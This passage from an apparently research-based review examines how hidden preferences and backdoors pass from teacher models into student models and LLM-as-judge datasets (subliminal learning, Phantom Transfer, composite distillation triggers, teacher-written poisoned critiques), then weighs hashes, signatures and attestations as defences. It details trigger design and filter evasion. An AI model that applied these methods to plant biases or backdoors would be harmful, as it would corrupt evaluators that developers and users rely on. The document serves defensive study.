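The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex it can be. In the researchers' tests, transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at higher ranks. A preference for dolphins did not transfer. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when the researchers left its system prompt empty.

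Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. A developer who updates all of a judge's weights may therefore face little risk from this form of subliminal learning. But results differ even for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

### Phantom Transfer

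Draganov and colleagues looked for a version that works with ordinary text and between unrelated models. They used Google's open model Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as teachers. A system prompt gave the teacher a preference for one of four targets, which the researchers say they picked arbitrarily: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher, also told to be as brief as possible, then answered everyday requests from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions. Brevity gave the dataset an innocent purpose and left little room for the preference to show.

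The researchers then used about 100 word patterns per target to remove records containing direct mentions or close associations, such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the UK. Next, GPT-5.1-mini, given a description of the attack, rated each remaining record three times for favourable sentiment, and the researchers dropped any record that received a rating above zero. The surviving text is dull. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the pro-UK teacher wrote "A software intermediary."

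The first four students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B, and OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After training, each student answered 50 versions of a request to name its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The table shows how often each student named the target. Students trained on clean data named it at most 2% of the time.

| Teacher | Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
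|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-12B | 62% | 92% | 18% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B | 42% | 74% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 92% | 2% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 34% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | OLMo-2-13B | 40% | 68% | 2% | 28% |

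These 32 results average 44%. The paper's text gives 51%, which matches the average for the Gemma teacher alone.

The preference clearly crossed between model families. GPT-4.1 affected another copy of itself much more than it affected the other students, but with the Gemma teacher, both OpenAI students picked up more of the preference on average than the Gemma student did. GPT-4.1 produced no effective pro-Stalin data, perhaps because it would not adopt the persona.

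Draganov and colleagues also trained three other students on 20,000 records from the Gemma teacher. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40%. Gemma-4-12B, from the same family as the teacher, named Reagan only 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. The Qwen result is the most relevant to judges, because many recent open judges start from a Qwen3 model.

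An attacker could not be sure that a particular target would work. The researchers tried 30 public figures with GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher and three sizes of Gemma 3 as students. In the largest student, six figures gained 38 percentage points or more, including Marie Curie, Nelson Mandela and Neil Armstrong, while nineteen changed by less than 10 points. Five, including Angela Merkel and Pablo Picasso, showed no change at any student size. Figures the student already favored tended to gain more, but the relationship was weak, especially in the largest student.

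The trait can also be a claim the model makes about itself. After training on 5,000 poisoned records, Llama-3.1-8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of answers to questions about it, compared with 16% after clean training. After training on a similar dataset, it claimed superior intelligence every time, compared with 10% of the time after clean training.

### Why it might cross between models

Draganov and colleagues suggest that the effect can carry over to a different model because models learn many of the same associations from the text they first train on, so a faint choice of words points to the same target in each. An accident in one model's weights can't easily explain that. Some records that survived the first filters fit the idea of shared associations. Asked for two examples of a liquid, the pro-UK teacher wrote "Tea. Rain." The pro-Reagan teacher completed a sentence about a holiday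 with "California". A reader who knew the target might notice a few of these, but filtering out such records failed to stop the transfer.

The effect also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. When the target was Catholicism, a Gemma-3 student trained on 5,000 records from the most open-ended prompts named it more than half the time. With the same number of records from moderately open prompts, the rate stayed below 20%. A request for a story gives the teacher more choices than a sum does, so a preference has more places to affect the wording.

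Draganov and colleagues also gave a teacher the preference with a steering vector instead of a system prompt. The teacher's text openly favoured the target, and the researchers did not filter it, yet in most tests students named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time. The researchers call this result confusing. It suggests that the amount of visible sentiment in a dataset does not reliably predict what a student will learn.

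The objection about LoRA may apply here too. Draganov and colleagues trained their Gemma and OLMo students with LoRA, and their GPT students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. The results therefore don't show that the preference would pass to a judge whose developer trains all its weights.

### A preference that appears only with a trigger

In the examples so far, the student's preference is always present. Draganov and colleagues also made a conditional version, in which the student was meant to favor Catholicism only when the prompt related to Reagan.

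They had Gemma-3 paraphrase the Alpaca prompts under the pro-Reagan system prompt and, separately, write answers under the pro-Catholic one. After filtering out overt references to Reagan and Catholicism, they combined 25,000 of these records with 25,000 clean ones and trained the original four students on the mixture. They then asked the students the 50 questions about religion with no added context, with an unrelated topic (robotics or jazz), with a mention of the United States, and with phrases naming Reagan.

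All four students named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned the United States or Reagan than when it mentioned an unrelated topic or none, and the Reagan phrases had the larger effect. The filters had removed references to Reagan from the training data, so a search of the dataset for the trigger phrases should find nothing. In *BadJudge*, by contrast, every poisoned record contained the trigger.

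The conditional attack is less precise than one triggered by a rare word, since a mention of the United States partly sets it off. It is also unreliable, because it worked much worse when the researchers swapped the subjects, making Catholicism the trigger and Reagan the target. The researchers poisoned half of the records, compared with 1% in the smallest *BadJudge* test, and the strength of Phantom Transfer depends on that share. Needing a large share is less of an obstacle for someone who controls the teacher, because the teacher writes every record.

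### From short answers to critiques

Judge data resembles the Phantom Transfer data in that the student learns to reproduce free text written by the teacher. In a critique, the teacher chooses which faults to mention, in what order and how harshly. Critiques are also much longer than the terse answers in these experiments. If transfer increases with the teacher's freedom, training on critiques should produce substantial transfer. But a critique has to discuss a particular response under a particular rubric, which leaves the teacher less freedom than a request for a story does. None of these studies measures where critiques fall between terse answers and stories.

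It is also unclear how a hidden preference would affect a judge's scores. A judge that had absorbed a liking for a company might give higher marks to answers that recommend its products, or it might name the company as its favourite when asked and still score answers about it fairly. Draganov and colleagues tested only what students said about themselves and their favourites, so concluding that a judge's verdicts would be biased requires a further inference.

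A bare score can carry much less hidden information. A choice among five scores conveys at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, and much of that must reflect the response's quality for the dataset to be useful. In the Feedback Collection, the script set the scores, so the teacher had no control over them.

Two studies have tested the next step in the chain, measuring how much of a judge's hidden preference passes to a model trained on its verdicts. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love an animal, acted as the judge. The researchers compared the judge's probabilities with those of a neutral judge, then labelled the list that the instruction favoured most as the winner and the one it favoured least as the loser. They trained one model on these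 labels and another on the reversed labels. The two models' preference for the animal differed by about 13 points for cats and lions but only 1.4 for pandas.

Those verdicts came from the judge's internal probabilities, which a published judge dataset does not contain. When the researchers asked the judge to choose between two lists in the ordinary way, the effect was weaker and inconsistent. When the judge was the neutral model instructed to love an animal, training on its choices produced less liking for that animal than training on the reverse of its choices, and this held for all three animals.

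Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge's scores as the reward for small Llama and Qwen models that wrote invented words or numbers. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. In 17 of them, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's preferred animal. The shifts were small, often changing the relative probability of the two animals by less than 10%, and the animal that students named changed in only two combinations. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

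Verdicts can therefore pass on a hidden trait, but these results suggest that they do so only weakly, especially between unrelated models. This counts in favour of Xu and colleagues' approach, in which the judge writes its own critiques and takes only the verdicts from existing data.

### Shared tastes without an attacker

Judges take on their teachers' tastes even without tampering. If the agreement rates in *How2Everything* all cover the same set of yes-or-no verdicts, the student judge sided with GPT-5, its teacher, in about four-fifths of the cases where GPT-5 and the human majority disagreed.

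*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a consequence for evaluations. Suppose one model, $M_G$, generates the training data for a student, $M_S$, and a judge, $M_J$, then scores the student's outputs $y_S$. Preference leakage occurs when the score is inflated because the judge is related to the model that generated the data. The comparison is with an unrelated judge, $M_{J'}$, that is equally good at assessing quality:

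$$\mathbb{E}\left[S_{M_J}(y_S \mid x)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[S_{M_{J'}}(y_S \mid x)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the score and $x$ is the prompt. An open judge could easily end up in this position. If GPT-4o wrote both a chatbot's training answers and a judge's training critiques, the judge might overrate the chatbot because both learned from GPT-4o. Magistrali and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured their own outputs or responses that resembled their training data.

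This makes a planted preference harder to recognise. A developer who noticed that a judge favoured one company's chatbots would have an innocent explanation, particularly if that company's model had written the critiques. Comparing the judge with others that had unrelated teachers could reveal the favouritism, but not whether anyone had intended it.

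## The view that text from a backdoored teacher carries little of its trigger

In Phantom Transfer, the teacher's preference could affect every answer it wrote. A teacher whose backdoor has a specific trigger, by contrast, behaves normally until the trigger appears, and a dataset builder who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it. On this view, a builder who collects only text from such a teacher will usually end up with a clean judge.

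The experiments again used general language models, mostly small ones, so applying their results to judges is an inference throughout.

### Why the trigger has to be in the prompts

Let $T$ be a backdoored teacher, $T_0$ the same model without the backdoor, and $t$ the trigger. A perfect backdoor changes nothing when the trigger is absent:

$$p_T(y \mid x) = p_{T_0}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ that does not contain } t$$

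If the builder's prompts never contain $t$, the two teachers give the same answers with the same probabilities. A student trained on either the text or the probabilities then has no example of the triggered behaviour to learn from.

The backdoor can therefore reach the student only if it also slightly changes the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. Real backdoors do this. In the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, the backdoored teachers refused 2% to 5.5% of prompts without the trigger, while the original models refused at most 1.5%. The question is whether a student that sees only the teacher's text can learn the backdoor from so small a change.

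### Training on text and on probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher on about 1,000 instructions. Half contained a trigger and had a fixed refusal sentence as the answer. They tried four triggers: a made-up word, two five-digit numbers, and a set of common words scattered through the prompt. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of prompts containing their trigger.

Each teacher then produced 3,000 continuations of number lists and 3,000 answers to questions from Dolly, a public dataset of human-written instructions. Some students trained on the text alone and others on the teacher's probabilities for the same text, so any difference between them had to come from the probabilities. The table shows how often students refused when the prompt contained the common-word trigger, which transferred best. Their teachers refused 99% (Qwen) and 100% (Gemma) of the time.

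| Student | Before training | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Across all triggers, no student trained on text refused more than 5.5% of triggered prompts. The average was 1.7%, slightly below the 2.2% for the same models before training.

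Less reassuringly, the paper's appendix shows that after training on the Dolly text, Gemma-4B gave each token of the refusal sentence a probability of about 25% on triggered prompts, up from about 4%, averaged over the four triggers. The teachers occasionally refused ordinary prompts, and some of those refusals probably ended up in the training text, which may explain the increase. Mansurov and colleagues don't report the same measurement for prompts without the trigger, so it is unclear whether the students learned anything about the trigger.

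Most of these results come from a single training run, and 3,000 examples is far fewer than the 100,000 in the Feedback Collection.

### Why benchmark knowledge passed through text

Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on benchmark questions and had them write number lists and Dolly answers. This time, training on the text was enough to raise a student's score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on the teacher's Dolly answers and to 56.3% after training on its number lists. Training on text from an ordinary teacher slightly lowered the score.

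Proponents of this view argue that benchmark training shifts a teacher's word choices almost everywhere, while a backdoor shifts them only near the trigger. A student therefore gets thousands of small hints about the benchmark and almost none about the backdoor.

The contrast is less clear than it looks. Gemma-2B gained less than half a point on ARC-Challenge, although its starting score of 77.8% left room to improve. On GPQA, a harder science test, number lists from the benchmark-trained teacher gave Qwen3-0.6B only three more correct answers out of 198 than lists from an ordinary teacher did. The teachers had also practised answering with a single letter, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

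Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while answers from an ordinary teacher had no such effect. The teacher and student were copies of the same model, and a student from another model family did not improve when trained on the teacher's answers.

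### Backdoors that fail even with probabilities

Training a student on the teacher's probabilities doesn't guarantee that the backdoor transfers either. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used six Llama 2 teachers that other researchers had backdoored to answer harmful requests. They trained clean Llama 2 students on the teachers' probabilities, using prompts from Alpaca. With the trigger present, no student gave a harmful answer more than 5.7% of the time.

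Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with success rates of 10% to 37%, so they had little to pass on. The sixth is better evidence because its backdoor worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher and 2.0% in the student. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the triggers being rare or absent in the Alpaca prompts.

They then designed a trigger for distillation. Its parts are common in the data a developer is likely to use, but they seldom all appear together. The teacher therefore looks normal on almost every prompt, while each part slightly raises the probability of the planted behaviour. Attack success in students varied widely, reaching about 60%. In one test, the planted behaviour was switching to French, and a Llama 3 student trained on Alpaca did so for 62.8% of triggered prompts. In the test with harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 23.9%.

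Transfer weakened when the researchers removed training prompts that contained any part of the trigger, so this attack also depends on what the prompts contain. De Muri and colleagues trained all their students on probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues' common-word trigger follows the same design, and it had almost no effect on students trained on text.

The two studies disagree about rare triggers. The made-up word used by Mansurov and colleagues passed through Dolly probabilities to Gemma-4B, which refused 41.5% of triggered prompts. The planted behaviour may explain the difference, because chatbots can already refuse requests, whereas answering harmful ones goes against their safety training.

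### How much text would be enough

The two training losses are closely related. If the teacher chooses each token $v$ at random according to its own probabilities, the text loss at that position has the average value

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_T}\left[-\log p_S(v)\right] = -\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_S(v)$$

The right-hand side equals the logit loss plus a term that doesn't depend on the student. Text therefore carries the same signal as the probabilities, but with much more noise. If the teacher gives a behaviour a 0.1% chance, it is visible in the probabilities at once but appears in only about one in a thousand text samples. With enough text, a faint leak should still reach the student.

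Dubiński and colleagues found that text from a backdoored teacher can carry its trigger to a student. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write lists of numbers, which contained no names or French. Students trained on about 90,000 of these lists and the teacher's probabilities answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never for other prompts.

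With text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists written by a teacher they had modified in a different way. The student first showed the backdoor after about 3.4 million training examples. Its French rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

This is the strongest evidence against the view, because neither the trigger nor the behaviour was in the data. But the effect probably poses little danger to today's open judges, because most judge datasets are far smaller and the student shared its teacher's base model, which few open judges do.

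### When the attacker can reach the responses being graded

Judge datasets mostly contain text, which favours this view. But a prompt asking the teacher to grade a response includes that response, which someone other than the builder often wrote. An attacker who has backdoored the teacher and can also get the trigger into some of those responses doesn't need access to the finished dataset, because the teacher writes the poisoned records when the builder sends it the responses to grade.

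Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested a close equivalent in *Inherited or Learned?*, although their models refused requests instead of grading. They put a two-letter trigger at the end of 150 out of 3,000 prompts and had a backdoored teacher answer all 3,000. A small Qwen student trained only on the resulting text refused 62% of triggered prompts. Training on the teacher's probabilities as well raised this to 95%.

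The student was also imprecise, refusing about 22% of prompts that ended in a different pair of letters. When the trigger was at random places in the prompts, the backdoor did not transfer to the Qwen student, even with the teacher's probabilities. In a test with probabilities, the backdoor transferred with 150 triggered prompts but not with 60.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without the teacher, using human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of prompts ending in the trigger, while the Qwen student refused only about 10%. For two of the three model families, then, the poisoned records accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's effect. This setup is close to the attack in which someone edits a dataset directly.

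Sumit and colleagues found that when no training prompt contained the trigger, students responded to it no more than to other letter pairs, even after training on probabilities. This evidence is limited because they counted only refusals in the exact planted wording. By a similar measure, all of Mansurov and colleagues' students scored zero, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts in its own words.

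How easily an attacker could do this to a judge dataset depends on where its contents come from. In *UltraFeedback*, a widely used preference dataset, GPT-4 grades four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from various sources, according to *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024). A contributor to one of those sources could place a trigger in a prompt, and the maker of a model whose responses are graded could place one in a response.

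The Feedback Collection is less exposed, because GPT-4 wrote almost all of it. A backdoored teacher could still add the trigger to responses meant to earn a score of 5. But that resembles the minimal-access attack in *BadJudge*, which barely worked.

A poisoned record from a backdoored teacher could also be harder to spot than an edited one. In *BadJudge*, the critique still listed the response's faults after the score had been changed to 5. A teacher that writes both the score and the critique could produce a critique that supports the false score. Some of Mansurov and colleagues' student models, which were trained on probabilities, invented excuses for refusing. One treated a five-digit trigger as a mistyped year.

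Some builders check the teacher's verdicts against existing labels, which would block part of this attack. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the teacher grades two responses separately without knowing which one an earlier label prefers, and the builder then uses that label to decide whether to keep the result. *RM-Distiller* has a setting that keeps only pairs where the teacher agrees with the original label. Either check would reject a false verdict that reversed the known order. The trigger would survive mainly in responses that deserved to win anyway, which is again the weak minimal-access case.

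### Whether stored probabilities reopen the channel

Some systems record the judge's probabilities rather than only its verdict. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) asks a model which of two responses is better and saves its probabilities for "1" and "2" as the label. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions earlier work that trained a student on such probabilities. *JudgeMoE* (2026) combines several judges using each one's probabilities for every possible score.

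Publishing these numbers in a judge dataset would open a partial logit channel. In an invented example, two teachers grade a response that contains part of a composite trigger. The clean teacher gives the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.08, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.02, while the backdoored teacher gives them 0.07, 0.64, 0.19 and 0.10. Both would most likely write a "3", but the average score rises from 3.16 to 3.32 with the backdoored teacher. A student trained on the stored probabilities could learn that difference over many records.

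No study has tested whether this would plant a backdoor. A judge dataset would store perhaps five numbers per record, far fewer than in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, where students saw up to 1,000 probabilities at every position in the answer. But the judge dataset's numbers describe the verdict, which is what the attacker wants to change.

In practice, the stored probabilities may add little information to the verdicts. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that a model's preference probabilities on popular datasets were mostly between 0.95 and 1.0. A teacher that has just written a critique is also likely to be nearly certain of the score that follows. A builder who doesn't need the probabilities could avoid the risk by publishing only the verdicts.

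### Why Phantom Transfer worked through text

The conditional version of Phantom Transfer seems to contradict this view. Its students trained only on text from which filters had removed open references to Reagan and Catholicism, yet they learned to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The results differ because of what remained in the training data.

| Experiment | Trigger in the training prompts | Planted behaviour in the answers | Result from text alone |
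|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | Absent as a whole; parts of one trigger common | Almost none | At most 5.5% refusal, about the same as before training |
| Sumit and colleagues, small Qwen student | Exact trigger in 150 of 3,000 | Full refusal to those 150 | 62% refusal |
| Draganov and colleagues, conditional version | Faint traces of Reagan in half of 50,000 | Faint traces of Catholicism in the same half | More mentions of Catholicism when the question named Reagan |
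| Dubiński and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Up to 17% French, after millions of examples |

Half of the records that Draganov and colleagues used probably kept some wording associated with Reagan in the prompt and some associated with Catholicism in the answer, so their student had many examples of the two together. Mansurov and colleagues' students had almost none.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, provide some evidence that such traces exist. They converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the list for a clean model's answer, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked up the 20 topics closest to that average. With a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, a topic related to the hidden target was among the 20 for 97% of datasets, while wrong targets matched 7% of the time.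 The traces were too faint to see in single records but added up over the whole dataset. These datasets carried an unconditional preference in every record, so it is an inference that datasets with a conditional preference contain similar traces of the trigger.

The planted behaviours also differ in how large a shift they need. A preference comes in degrees, and a small shift can change which religion a model names, while a refusal appears only after a much larger shift.

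The experiments suggest that a backdoor triggered by a secret password would be hard to pass from a compromised teacher to a judge, but one triggered by a subject might carry over. If the trigger were a company's name or a political topic, ordinary judge data could contain it many times without the attacker adding it. The teacher would then write biased critiques for the builder's own prompts, and training on that text alone could be enough to give the judge the same bias.

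## The view that provenance checks should carry the defence

On this view, developers should refuse a judge dataset that comes without a record of who made it, what went into it and whether anyone has changed it since. Companies usually want to know the same things about software they install from a supplier.

The case for provenance checks starts with dataset editing, the only attack described so far that researchers have tested on judges trained to apply a rubric. An edit always leaves a difference between the original file and the altered one, which a provenance check can find even if the trigger is an ordinary phrase that no reader would notice. One record from the dataset's builder can also protect everyone who downloads the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, also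 advises people who train models to treat data poisoning as a supply-chain problem.

### What each check proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single verdict from 3 to 5 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of a developer's copy matches the builder's, the two files are identical.

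The developer has to get the builder's hash from somewhere the attacker can't reach, because an intruder who replaces a file can also replace a hash posted next to it. The NSA guidance gives an example where hashes work well. Some datasets are lists of links to other people's websites, and an attacker can buy an expired web address, sometimes for as little as 60 dollars, and change what it serves. If the curator has published a hash for each item, users can discard anything that no longer matches.

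Pinning means requesting one fixed version of a dataset instead of the latest. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, its datasets are stored as repositories in Git, a system that keeps a history of changes. Git gives each saved change, called a commit, an identifier, or hash, computed from the files and the earlier history. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* says a user can request a version by branch, tag or commit hash, but only the commit hash always refers to the same version. A branch such as "main" changes with every new commit to it, and someone with enough access can move a tag. Pinning protects a developer from later edits, but not from poisoned data already in the pinned version.

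A signature adds an identity. The publisher computes the hash $h$ of the dataset $D$ and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature $s$:

$$h = H(D), \qquad s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, h), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, h, s) = \text{true}$$

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, so it matters who holds the key. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that users can detect changes made at the hosting site when the publisher signs the file, but not when the site signs on the publisher's behalf.

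Someone who steals a publisher's private key can put a valid signature on a poisoned file. Sigstore, a free signing service, offers some protection by adding each signature to a public log that nobody can rewrite undetected. Publishers who watch the log can spot signatures they didn't make, as PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes.

These checks don't cover what happened before the publisher signed the dataset. To verify those earlier steps, the builder needs a signed record of the generation run, which software engineers call an attestation. The record below is an invented example.

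| Field | Invented content | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Exact model version, reached directly from its maker | Query the same version, if it is still available |
| Prompts | Hash of a file of 50,000 grading requests | Confirm that the published prompts are the listed ones |
| Settings | Randomness setting of 1.0, one answer per request | Repeat the run under the same conditions |
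| Script | Commit hash of the generation code | Read how the code chooses and discards answers |
| Raw answers | Hash of all 50,000 answers before filtering | Run the filter again and compare the result |
| Published file | Hash of the 41,200 records that remained | Confirm that a download came from this run |

With the raw answers and the code, an outsider can repeat the script's selection of records exactly.

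The record is more reliable if software writes it during the run. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking how developers build models, collects this information close to each step instead of adding it after the dataset is finished. Even then, the software records only the request it sent and the answer it received. It can't confirm that the service ran the model it named, so verifying the teacher's identity is a separate problem.

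A lineage record extends the history to derived datasets by listing the parent datasets with their hashes, the code that changed them and the hash of the result. If the step was mechanical, such as drawing a random sample with a saved seed, anyone can repeat it and should get an identical file. If a language model rewrote or relabelled the records, repeating the step will give somewhat different text, and someone has to judge whether the two versions are close enough.

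Developers can link these records in a Merkle graph, which *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes in a review of the field. They hash each item, then hash the hashes together until a single value covers the data, code, settings and model, so changing any item changes the final value. If the builder arranges a dataset's records as a simple tree, a user can also confirm that one record belongs to it without downloading the rest, using about $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ hashes for 100,000 records. A project that borrowed 20,000 pairs from an older judge dataset could use this to prove that each pair was genuine.

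Lineage records are also useful after an attack. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, proposed using them to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset, ideally before anyone deploys those models.

### Which checks cover which attacks

The table lists these checks against the five points where an attacker could reach a record. The last row is the re-query audit, in which an auditor sends sampled records back to the named teacher.

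| Check | Compromised teacher | Dishonest relay | Generation script | Hosted file | Later copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | No | No | No | Yes, with a trusted original hash | Shows that a copy differs, but not why |
| Pinned version | No | No | No | Yes, for edits after the pinned version | No |
| Publisher's signature | No | No | No | Yes, unless the attacker can sign as the publisher | Shows who signed the copy |
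| Signed run record | Names the teacher only | Shows at most that the builder used a relay | Yes, if someone reads and reruns the code | Yes, through the file's hash | Gives an original to compare with |
| Lineage record | No | No | No | No | Yes, if someone can rerun the steps |
| Re-query audit | No | False verdicts, if the auditor avoids the relay | False verdicts, but not biased selection | False verdicts, with a large enough sample | False verdicts, where the copy keeps the teacher's |

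The hosted file is the best protected of the five. A developer with a trusted hash would have rejected the poisoned data in *BadJudge* without reading it, and a comparison with the original would have shown every edit.

No check in the table detects a compromised teacher. Supporters can answer that the evidence for that attack on judges is indirect, and that developers should deal first with an attack known to work. They can add that recording the teacher's exact version limits the damage, because developers will know which datasets to withdraw if someone later finds a backdoor in that version.

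### Standards and official guidance

The NSA guidance recommends hashes, a ledger of changes that nobody can edit afterwards, and digital signatures. The original data should be signed, and each revision should be signed by the person who made it. This recommendation covers datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which are the closest match to judge data. The guidance also advises developers to check the data store's certificate at each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

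Other guidance concerns the bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems. The entry for each dataset includes a hash, the dataset's provenance and any dataset from which it largely derives. Provenance can cover the creator, the labelling steps and, for synthetic data, the methods used to produce it. A model's description can include the models its developer distilled it from, so a full entry for an open judge would list its teacher.

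The G7 list is voluntary, and the working group says a bill of materials is not enough without other security tools. Builders also decide how much detail to give in the dataset entries. "Written by GPT-4" might pass as a description of how synthetic data was produced, although it doesn't give enough information to repeat the run.

Signing tools are further along for models than for datasets. Google (2025) named datasets as a future goal when it announced the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, have adopted the related standard for models. The SciPy proposal would put datasets and models in one signed list, and *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that authenticates both and focuses on hashing very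 large files. Many judge datasets have around 100,000 text records, far less data than the weights of a large model, so the technical obstacles to signing a judge dataset are small.

### What public datasets use now

Every dataset on Hugging Face has a version history, but signing commits is optional. Git does not check that the person named as the author of a commit made it, as Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* warns. The site marks a commit "Verified" if the author has signed it and registered the key.

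That mark proves less than a signature on the whole dataset. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that it covers only the changes in one commit, and that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in the same history. The user also relies on the site to display the mark accurately. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a Hugging Face representative confirmed that the site did not publish users' public keys, so a person checking signatures on their own computer could get a result that differs from the website's. The company may have changed this since.

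Schorlemmer and colleagues found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face models were sound, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a registry for Java software. Their figures are from 2024 and cover models, not datasets.

Many datasets also lack documentation. *SIEVE* (2025) cites an audit in which only 30.9% of dataset repositories on Hugging Face had any text in their description page, although those accounted for 95% of downloads. A popular judge dataset therefore probably has a description, but the description may not give a usable history of the data. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) could identify links to other datasets for only 68 of 2,406 datasets (2.8%).

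Records linking datasets to the models trained on them are also poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets in the designated field. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 models there, and these bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. If someone found a poisoned judge dataset, most of the judges trained on it would be hard to trace.

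Supporters of provenance checks can reasonably blame their shortcomings on the rules rather than the method. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four software package registries and found that nearly every package was signed where the registry required it. Where a registry supplied dedicated tools, all the signatures were sound. Neither news of attacks nor new recommendations had a visible effect on signing. If datasets follow the same pattern, a signing requirement from Hugging Face would achieve more than further guidance.

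### A valid signature on poisoned data

A valid signature proves only who signed the data. If the teacher was compromised, or someone edited the records before the builder signed them, every later check will confirm the poisoned file as authentic.

A recent attack on ordinary software shows how malicious files can carry valid provenance. The project behind SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, describes the attack in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, an open-source project. Each package had a cryptographically valid attestation with the correct source repository and build process, because the attackers' code had run inside TanStack's real release system. Checking that the packages came from the expected builder would not have detected the attack.

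SLSA's third level would have blocked the route these attackers took, because it requires the build system to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing credentials. TanStack's system was at the second level. A dataset builder could apply the same rule by running the generation script on a platform that signs the record itself, so that nobody who can change the script can also forge the record.

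Stricter checks by the platform still wouldn't show whether the teacher model's verdicts can be trusted. In a software build, people can read the source code, and building it again should produce the same program. But the most important step in making a judge dataset takes place inside a model that the builder usually can't inspect. The platform can accurately record that a service returned a 5, but that record doesn't show whether an honest model would have given a 3.

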